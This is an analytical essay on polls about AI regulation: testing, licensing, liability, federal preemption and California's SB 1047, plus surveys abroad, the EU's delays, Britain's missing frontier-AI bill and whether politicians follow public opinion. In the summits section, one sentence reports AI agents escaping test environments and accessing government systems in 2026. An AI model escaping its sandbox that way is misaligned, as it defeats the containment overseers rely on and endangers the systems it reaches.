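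The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking for a decision. In July 2025, 74 percent favored requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. A majority also found the argument that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy convincing, so some people must have supported the policy despite finding the objection convincing. However, disclosure is a lighter burden than testing, and the question was not specifically about frontier models.

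### Licensing

A few polls have asked about government approval before release, one form of licensing. The AI Policy Institute ran one in January 2025 for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73 percent of respondents supported mandatory safety standards together with approval by a government board, which would have to certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Seven percent preferred no regulation and 20 percent were unsure.

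An earlier AI Policy Institute poll offered four approaches, ranging from a pause to letting companies develop AI freely. Eighty percent of respondents chose mandatory standards, with models released only after a board had certified them (*Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*).

Both questions combined the approval board with safety standards, so people who wanted the standards but disliked the board could not say so, and we can't tell how many there were. The June 2026 question about required safeguards did not mention a board, and its result, 78 percent, falls between the other two. If voters strongly disliked a board, both questions that included one would probably have drawn less support than the one that didn't.

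In the Verasight survey, 80 percent supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. This power is weaker than licensing. Suppose an agency can examine ten models a year and companies finish thirty. Companies could release the other twenty without waiting if the agency can only block releases, but would have to hold them back under licensing. A voter might therefore support the power to block releases but dislike licensing.

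In a September 2025 Demand Progress poll, 76 percent of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. A license applicant would have to offer that kind of proof. But the question did not say who would judge the proof, and it immediately followed a question about weapons and blackmail.

Nearly three in four respondents in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". This sounds like licensing, since drug companies must run years of clinical trials and the government can then refuse approval. Presumably some respondents had the whole process in mind, and others only thought that testing was sensible.

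Support for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals is weaker evidence than support for a licensing system whose rules the pollster had described. Many of the same people also supported regulating AI like software. In Bryson Gillette's results, Republicans and people who work in technology ranked the software model above the pharmaceutical one, while independents and college graduates ranked the pharmaceutical model higher.

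A better question would state which models need a license, who decides, what the developer has to prove and how long the decision takes. Pollsters could vary those features in a conjoint experiment to test, for example, whether support falls when approval takes a year instead of a month. It would also be useful to ask about approval before training, since all the questions above concern release or deployment. Requiring a license to train could stop a developer before there was a model to test.

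### Liability

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute over AI agents is whether a developer should pay for harm its AI system causes even if the developer was careful. The article describes a case from Australia in which a man wanted to join a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took someone else's place.

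Under a negligence rule, the person who lost the place would have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by never testing whether the agent would break into other systems. Strict liability would remove that burden. If the law gave developers immunity, the person could still sue the user, but not the developer. Courts can also divide responsibility among several companies.

There is little recent polling on liability. The most useful question comes from the same September 2025 Demand Progress survey. Fifty-nine percent thought people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold AI developers or deployers liable. Twenty percent wanted Congress to protect AI companies from liability, and 21 percent were unsure.

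The question's example of unintended harm was helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, which made immunity for companies hard to choose. More people might have chosen it if the example had been milder, such as bad advice about a tax return. The question also doesn't measure support for strict liability, because people who want all developers to pay for harm and people who want only careless ones to pay could both have picked the 59 percent option.

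The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, an older, undated release, has the same problem. It reports that 73 percent of respondents thought AI companies should be liable for harm from technology they create. Taken literally, that is strict liability, which applies even when a company has been careful, but respondents may have assumed that somebody was careless.

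These results suggest that most Americans would oppose full immunity for developers, but they don't show how many want strict liability. A pollster could find out by describing a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and asking whether the developer, the user or the victim should bear the loss from an accident. The question should also mention that developers might raise prices or withdraw products if they had to pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

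### Opposite headlines about one bill

In 2024, the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Supporters and opponents both published polls. Voters appeared to favor the bill by a wide margin in some and to oppose it in another.

| Date in 2024 | Poll | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI Policy Institute | California voters | 59% | 20% |
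| Aug. 9–12 | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| Sept. 13–14 | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The question in AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer "did not take appropriate precautions". This is close to a negligence rule, which is hard to oppose without seeming to defend carelessness. Respondents also read arguments from both sides. In the survey's wording, opponents argued that the bill would create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small developers most.

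The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the rival poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs to California within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests, cyberattacks or bioweapons.

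Opinion probably did not change that much in a few weeks, since polls before and after the August one found majorities in favor. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill and were judging the description they were given. The Rosenblatt result is best read as a rough estimate of how the bill would have done if voters had heard only from its opponents.

The September poll is the most informative. The AI Policy Institute wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. Respondents first read the opponents' argument that SB 1047 could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill, with support at 68 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans.

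Later questions in that poll suggest how a public campaign might have gone. When respondents compared more of the two sides' arguments, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they saw which politicians, newspapers and technology figures were on each side, 48 percent agreed more with supporters and 33 percent with opponents. Supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15, though the drop may partly reflect differences between the questions. A better-funded opposition might have reduced the lead further.

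Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The group co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll, and most people in a national sample can't vote for California's governor.

### Preemption

Polls generally find that voters oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists two from 2025. A May survey by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, found that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. A November YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that 57 percent opposed blocking state AI rules through the annual defense bill and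 19 percent supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25 percent. Some respondents may have objected mainly to putting AI policy in a defense bill.

A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute offered more choices. Sixteen percent of voters said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress passes legislation. The other 14 percent were unsure. Republicans were only slightly more willing than Democrats to bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent to 16 percent.

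The AI Policy Institute adds the 50 and 20 percent and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. One could equally add the 50 and 16 percent and conclude that 66 percent would accept an end to state regulation once Congress had acted. The two totals suggest that voters mainly object to preemption that leaves no rules in place, and that a federal law with real safety requirements could override state laws without much protest. This is a guess about the middle 50 percent, because respondents weren't told how strong the federal law would be.

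Polls on which level of government should regulate AI also seem to conflict. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in February and March 2026, 52 percent of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure. In the Echelon survey, voters trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Someone can want national rules because AI companies operate nationally, and still doubt that Congress will write good ones. The SB 1047 polls differed for a similar reason. Voters preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent in the Bold Decision poll, but by 47 to 34 percent they wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act.

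### Polls by news organizations and universities

Advocates paid for much of this polling, so polls from organizations that don't campaign on AI are a useful comparison. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026. Seventy-seven percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked what regulations should prioritize, 80 percent chose protecting the public interest and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to choose protection (77 versus 83 percent).

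Fifty-four percent of these voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51 percent who said the same of the federal government. So not all of them were asking for strict government control. The poll supports the claim that voters want action on AI, but it doesn't show whether they want licensing, testing or liability.

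The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65 percent said "too little", compared with 68 percent in June and July, a difference within the margin of error. Only 8 percent said "too much" each time. In June and July, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said "too little". That 22-point gap is much wider than the gaps on testing in the AI Policy Institute's survey, perhaps because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done while a Republican was president.

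Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar trend, with the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rising from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. Advocates' poll wording is therefore not the only source of the majority for more regulation, even if it exaggerated support for particular measures.

### Regulation by a government people don't trust

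Many people who want regulation doubt that the government can do it well. In January 2026, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023, according to Fox News (2026). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported a May 2026 survey in which two-thirds expected that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Americans in the September AP-NORC poll also had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

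One explanation is that people expect the government to be too lenient. Someone who thinks lobbyists will weaken any AI law can want a strict one without expecting to get it. In an April 2025 Pew report that Public Citizen cites, about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Americans trust AI companies even less. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the company, and 35 percent weren't sure.

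Some of the distrust is about government power. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a February poll for the free-speech group FIRE, found that 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share had concerns about government regulation. The phrase "state bureaucrats" in the Bold Decision question appealed to that distrust.

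Distrust of government may explain why support falls when the government has a larger role. In Verasight's survey, support for a federal power to block releases was 9 points lower than support for independent review. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71 percent supported the bill that would make companies run safety tests, 65 percent supported a formal review process and 59 percent supported testing by government experts. Each of these measures still had majority support, and the questions differed in other ways. But legislators seeking the widest support could require companies to hire independent testers. In a 2025 Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 72 percent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

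Support for federal testing may also depend on who is president. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but in the AI Policy Institute toplines only 56 percent of Democrats supported testing by government experts, compared with 65 percent of Republicans. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it fits the January Fox News poll, in which most of Trump's MAGA supporters, unlike voters as a whole, were confident that the government could regulate AI. If partisanship is the reason, Republicans could be less willing to accept the same tests under a Democratic president.

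## What do people in other countries want, and have their governments followed?

In most countries surveyed, people want AI regulated and put safety ahead of innovation, though often by modest margins and with different ideas about who should write the rules. Governments have only partly followed their wishes. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 but has since postponed much of it. In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its ministers still haven't introduced a bill.

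### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared opinion in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 the polling company Dynata put the same kind of choice to 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. The proposals could differ in three ways:

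- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against harm from AI or technological innovation.
- The authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied at either the national or the international level.

A respondent might have to choose between national safety rules written by her government and international innovation rules written by technology firms. If she wants safety but trusts firms more than officials, she has to decide which matters more. Each person made nine such choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war.

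A computer combined the features at random, so safety proposals had a government author as often as innovation proposals did. If safety proposals won more often, the cause must have been their purpose or chance.

Across all seven countries, safety proposals won 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Half of all proposals win, so this means about 56 percent against 44. But in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and respondents had no chance to express a preference about it. In the other 57 percent, the gap was about

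12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points.

People who had to choose between safety and innovation therefore picked safety about 60 percent of the time.

That is a clear preference, but some respondents probably held it weakly. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8 percent of the time, almost 12 points more often than the second. This effect was more than half as large as the effect of protecting people instead of promoting innovation. The proposals were placed in random order, so the habit does not bias the results. About 39 percent of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed.

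The other two features mattered much less. Government rules beat company rules by about 3 points, and international rules beat national ones by a similar margin. If we add the three effects, government-written international safety rules would win about 59 percent of the time, and company-written national innovation rules about 41 percent. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the first combination to the EU's approach and the second to the American one.

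### Differences between countries

The table shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and which option respondents in each country preferred.

| Country | Support for regulation | Purpose | Authors | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, not significant | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
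| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, not significant | No clear preference | International |

Safety came out ahead in every country, but in China the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference on average, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. India's result also fell just short of significance, though the study mentions this only in its supplement. Both results become significant without the weights that make each sample resemble the national population.

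Brazilians' slight preference for self-regulation seems to come from the questions about work, since it did not appear for policing or war. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies where they think the state is poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology. Brazilians may also find it natural for employers to make the rules for their own workplaces.

The Chinese and American publics were the only two in the study that did not prefer international rules, though American respondents were about evenly split rather than opposed. This is awkward for anyone who hopes for a treaty on frontier models, which would need both countries because they are the two leading AI powers.

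Richer and better-educated respondents cared less about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and it also leaned more toward government rules. Most politicians and senior officials come from the first group, so they may underestimate how much everyone else wants safety.

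Lundgren and Tallberg describe no adjustment for country in this comparison, so part of the difference between classes may be a difference between countries. In the Indian sample, 48 percent of respondents had high incomes and 58 percent were highly educated, compared with 13 and 25 percent in Germany. The high-status group therefore probably contains many Indians, whose preference for safety was weak in general.

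Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same kind of regulation. But in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that support for legal requirements in Germany depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Their data came from an earlier survey for the German government, in which interviewers telephoned a probability sample of 1,506 people in June 2023. That survey measured politics by how people intended to vote, while Lundgren and Tallberg used views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. People can follow their party on AI without holding economic views that explain its position, which fits how American opinion divided in 2026.

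### What the experiment can't tell us

The experiment asked about work, policing and war, not frontier models, so respondents may have been thinking of hiring software, police cameras and drones. Someone who wants strict rules for police cameras may have no view on whether a company should train a larger model. The results were similar in all three areas, which makes it more likely that people would also favor safety for frontier models, but only a survey could confirm that.

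The proposals were also hypothetical and did not specify what people would gain or give up, such as a number of jobs or a particular cure from "innovation", or a year's delay for "safety". Respondents could not choose to have no regulation, but few of them can have objected to it altogether, because they rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

Dynata recruited respondents through online panels and filled quotas for age, gender and education. This method works less well where many people are offline or did not finish school. Only 5 percent of the Indian sample had low education, and weighting to correct for this made one Indian respondent count as much as 17 average ones. Most Indians probably know less about AI than this sample did, since Pew Research Center found that only 14 percent of adults in India had heard a lot about it, compared with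 about half in Germany, France, Japan and the United States.

Chinese respondents also answered under censorship, which Lundgren and Tallberg do not list among their limitations. A Chinese panel member may hesitate to tell a survey company that she would rather have technology firms or foreigners regulate AI than her own government. The experiment partly hides her opinion, because she can claim she chose a proposal for its other features, but with only three features it doesn't hide much. The Chinese preferences for government authority and national rules are therefore less trustworthy than the result on safety, where respondents could choose either answer without criticizing the state.

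### Worry and trust around the world

Larger surveys cover more countries but ask simpler questions. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries how they felt about AI. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and that people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Attitudes had changed little since a jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

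*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, which found that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited, but in many countries the largest group was equally excited and concerned. Someone with mixed feelings could support a safety test and still oppose a pause.

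Countries differ more in whom their people trust to regulate AI. Most people in Pew's survey trusted their own country to do it effectively, and more trusted the EU than trusted the United States or China. *Public Opinion*, a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that on average 54 percent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81 percent in Singapore, 76 percent in Indonesia and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of the countries compared.

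People who trust their government to regulate AI do not necessarily want strict rules. Southeast Asians are also the most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a Singaporean may trust her government to regulate AI because she expects it to promote the technology. Polls on testing show that Americans want more regulation even though they have little trust in their government.

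### Slowdowns, licensing and liability

British polls come closest to the American questions about slowing down. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that favors stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,928 British adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an article by one of its associate directors, reports that 89 percent agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". The question mentions the delay, but agreement bias may have raised the result because respondents were asked to agree or disagree. The question also concerns the release of products, and a company could meet that demand while training new models as fast as before.

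Only 38 percent agreed that keeping pace with other countries on AI was important "even if this means lighter rules". This result is more revealing because agreement bias should have raised it too, yet it was less than half the other figure.

An undated poll by the research company Public First found that 21 percent of British adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. The rest include people who were unsure, so the result doesn't show how many would support a ban.

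The institute's poll also covered parts of a licensing system. Eighty-two percent supported mandatory safety testing, and 89 percent wanted the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use and distribution of AI that has caused harm. As with the American question about blocking releases, support for this power doesn't show support for licensing.

The evidence is thinnest on liability. Lundgren and Tallberg did not include it in their proposals, and Parker reports no question about who should pay when AI causes harm, so it is hard to say whether Europeans would have cared when the EU abandoned its plan for an AI liability law.

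### The European Union postpones its rules

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept liability based on negligence but made negligence easier to prove. For example, if a hiring program unfairly rejected a job applicant, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about how the program worked. If the company had broken its legal duties, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the program's decision.

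The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must approve such a law. The announcement came in February 2025, on the same day that the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris, and critics suspected American pressure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied this and said the Commission wanted to encourage investment.

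Europeans still have some protection. A revised Product Liability Directive requires producers to pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, including AI, even if they were careful. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. The rejected job applicant would probably get nothing under it, because she was not injured and her property was not damaged.

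The EU then delayed part of the AI Act, its main AI law. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and most of those duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

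When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and that some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a company that sells hiring software would have to guess what counts as adequate testing. But Parker warned that the wider package, which also affected privacy law, would be "the greatest reversal of digital rights in a generation".

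Polls can't show whether the delay went against what people wanted. Someone who puts safety ahead of innovation might accept a 16-month wait for rules that work, or might suspect that the next deadline will slip too. Officials blamed late standards, disagreement between institutions and the need for investment, and did not argue that voters found the rules too strict. If those were the real reasons, public opinion did not force the delay.

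The EU retreated only in part. The Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. More important for AI safety, the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay. These duties include assessing and reducing serious risks. The delay therefore matters less to Europeans who worry mainly about frontier models than to those who worry about hiring software.

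### Britain's missing bill

A British government can pass laws more easily than an American president or the European Commission. Labour has a large majority in the House of Commons, no president can veto its bills, and by convention the House of Lords does not vote down measures from the governing party's manifesto. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". If the public wants such a law and the government does not pass one, the obstacle is probably within the government or outside the country.

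The public does seem to want regulation. In a survey of 3,513 people, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). In the institute's poll later that year, 89 percent said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1 percent said it was not at all important. Hersey (2025) reported this as a demand for a regulator, which goes a little further than the poll supports, because someone can consider independence important without wanting a new agency.

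The day before the institute published those results in December 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", preferring to look for particular areas that needed rules. At the start of the year Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had offered businesses stability and said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". In the institute's poll, 84 percent worried that the government would put the technology industry's needs ahead of the public's.

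By October 2026, Andy Burnham was prime minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described his government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not control. The government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to find out about serious AI incidents and near misses.

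Days later it proposed a clause for that bill that went further. According to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would give them real power over frontier developers, but companies could still release models without anyone's approval.

A cross-party committee of MPs wanted much more. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI protections, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, require evidence of safety before release and stop a dangerous deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers can refuse to show it a new model before release and can ignore its findings if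 their own tests are more reassuring.

On December 6, 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, arguing mainly that the country might lose access to the newest models. He also argued that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that a country with strict rules but no AI companies is as badly off as one with many companies and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He told reporters that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

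The danger he described is plausible. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company might decide that a British license was not worth the trouble. Constantin also reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. If a developer stopped sharing models before release, Britain would know less about the risks.

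Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The main American developers still sell in the EU even though the AI Act imposes duties on them, which gives his argument some support. Ministers also resisted a bill in 2025 for other reasons, such as the need to understand AI first and to give businesses stability. The fear of losing access may be sincere, but it is probably not the only thing that has held the bill back.

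Voters may not share this fear. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should prioritize British AI companies "even if that means not using more powerful AI products" from abroad. Some of the others were presumably neutral, and people who agreed may not have imagined losing a chatbot they use every day. Still, the poll suggests that the public would accept more of this risk than Reynolds would, and 82 percent supported the mandatory testing that he rejected. On the available evidence, British public opinion leaves room for stricter AI policy, and dependence on foreign developers is more likely to be what limits it.

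### China

Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they still have reasons to watch public opinion, since anger that spreads online can turn into protest. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed couriers to ride dangerously fast, and the article caused an outcry. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect such workers' rights when they assign orders and set pay and hours. The order of events suggests that public anger helped bring about the rules, although the government was already tightening its control over technology companies.

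China also has something close to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms to offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The authorities can therefore keep a model off the market, but much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. A Chinese respondent who tells Dynata that she wants government rules may be worried about loss of control or fraud, and the government may respond with stricter censorship.

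People in China are also often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons, according to *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Together with the weak preference for safety in the conjoint experiment, this suggests that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow development than European leaders do, though surveys conducted under censorship can't establish that with much confidence.

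### From "safety" to "action" at the summits

Governments' interest in AI safety has risen and fallen much faster than public opinion. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international "AI Safety Summit", where governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. France called its February 2025 summit in the same series the "AI Action Summit". US Vice President JD Vance told the audience there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," as Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit".

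The public had not lost interest in safety. Ipsos found little change in attitudes after 2023, and in Britain the share who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose by 10 points around the time of the shift. Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank that studies extreme risks, suggests other explanations, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. She also expected that an AI incident might revive politicians' interest.

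Several incidents followed in 2026, and British officials began to talk about safety again. The committee wrote its November report after AI agents escaped from test environments and accessed government systems. Around the start of December, the head of the intelligence service MI6 called for pre-release testing to become the norm, and King Charles hosted a summit where participants agreed on a set of AI principles.

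The committee also wants a global convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of major economies. Reynolds's objection that no country can regulate frontier AI alone would not apply to a convention that the United States and China joined. In the seven-country experiment, British respondents preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents did not.

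## Does AI matter enough to voters to move politicians?

AI probably changed few votes in the November 2026 midterms, when most Americans were more concerned about prices, corruption and Donald Trump. But voters rejected data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, nearly everywhere they appeared on a local ballot. Candidates in both parties had already begun to oppose data centers. There is much less evidence that candidates feared losing votes over frontier models, even though large majorities tell pollsters they want those models tested.

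### When majorities get their way

Popular policies are often not adopted. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 paper by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which side the major interest groups took. When they included all three in one statistical model, affluent people and interest groups had a large influence on the outcome, and average citizens had almost none.

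Critics who reanalyzed the data pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that when two groups' opinions are this similar, the original model tends to underestimate the middle's influence. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because richer people happen to agree have no influence of their own.

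A less disputed result, that policy change is hard no matter who wants it, matters more for AI. Even when about 80 percent of the public favored a proposal, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. It would therefore not be unusual for a testing law with 71 percent support to fail.

State governments are no more reliable at following public opinion. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated each state's opinion on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. States where more people favored a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both can be true because more support can improve a policy's chances even if most states adopt it only when support is far above 50 percent. Policy matched opinion more often on issues that attracted more attention.

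Demand for a policy also depends on how much of it people already have. In his 1995 article *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien compared opinion on government spending with actual budgets, and found that the public's appetite for more spending fell after spending rose. He describes this as

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Suppose voters want AI rules of strictness 6 on a scale of 10 and the government supplies 1. They ask for 5 more points. If a new law raises the level to 4, they ask for only 2, although their ideal has not changed. Large majorities who tell pollsters that the government has done too little on AI are therefore partly responding to how little it has done. A mild law could satisfy many of them and leave less pressure for a strict one.

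Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) explains why business often wins on issues that few voters follow. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which most voters ignored. Managers had expertise that politicians needed, and journalists often relied on managers to explain the issue, so politicians had little reason to overrule the managers. Business lost much of this advantage when an issue became prominent, because politicians then had to consider what voters would think. The details of a safety test for frontier models are at least as technical as takeover law, and the developers know the most about them.

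### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on gun buyers are a useful comparison because they have been more popular than any AI rule and Americans have argued about them for decades. In early 2013, soon after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported checks on all buyers. That April, 54 of 100 senators voted to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online, but the measure needed 60 votes and failed.

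Opponents of the bill cared more. That year, Pew found that about a quarter of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group that takes a position on gun policy, compared with about one in twenty of those who put gun control first. A senator could expect to lose more votes by supporting the bill than by opposing it, even in a state where most people wanted it.

Support for background checks was also lower in referendums than in polls. In 2016 Maine rejected a referendum on wider background checks by about 52 to 48 percent, and Nevada approved one by less than a point. Campaigns had time to criticize the details, and people who had liked the idea in a poll could dislike the actual law. Support for AI testing could fall similarly.

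But AI regulation has no bloc of opponents like the gun owners who vote on gun control alone. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 8 percent preferred no regulation to required safeguards, and few of them are likely to choose a senator based on that issue. The determined opponents of AI rules are mostly companies and investors, who have a lot of money but cast few votes.

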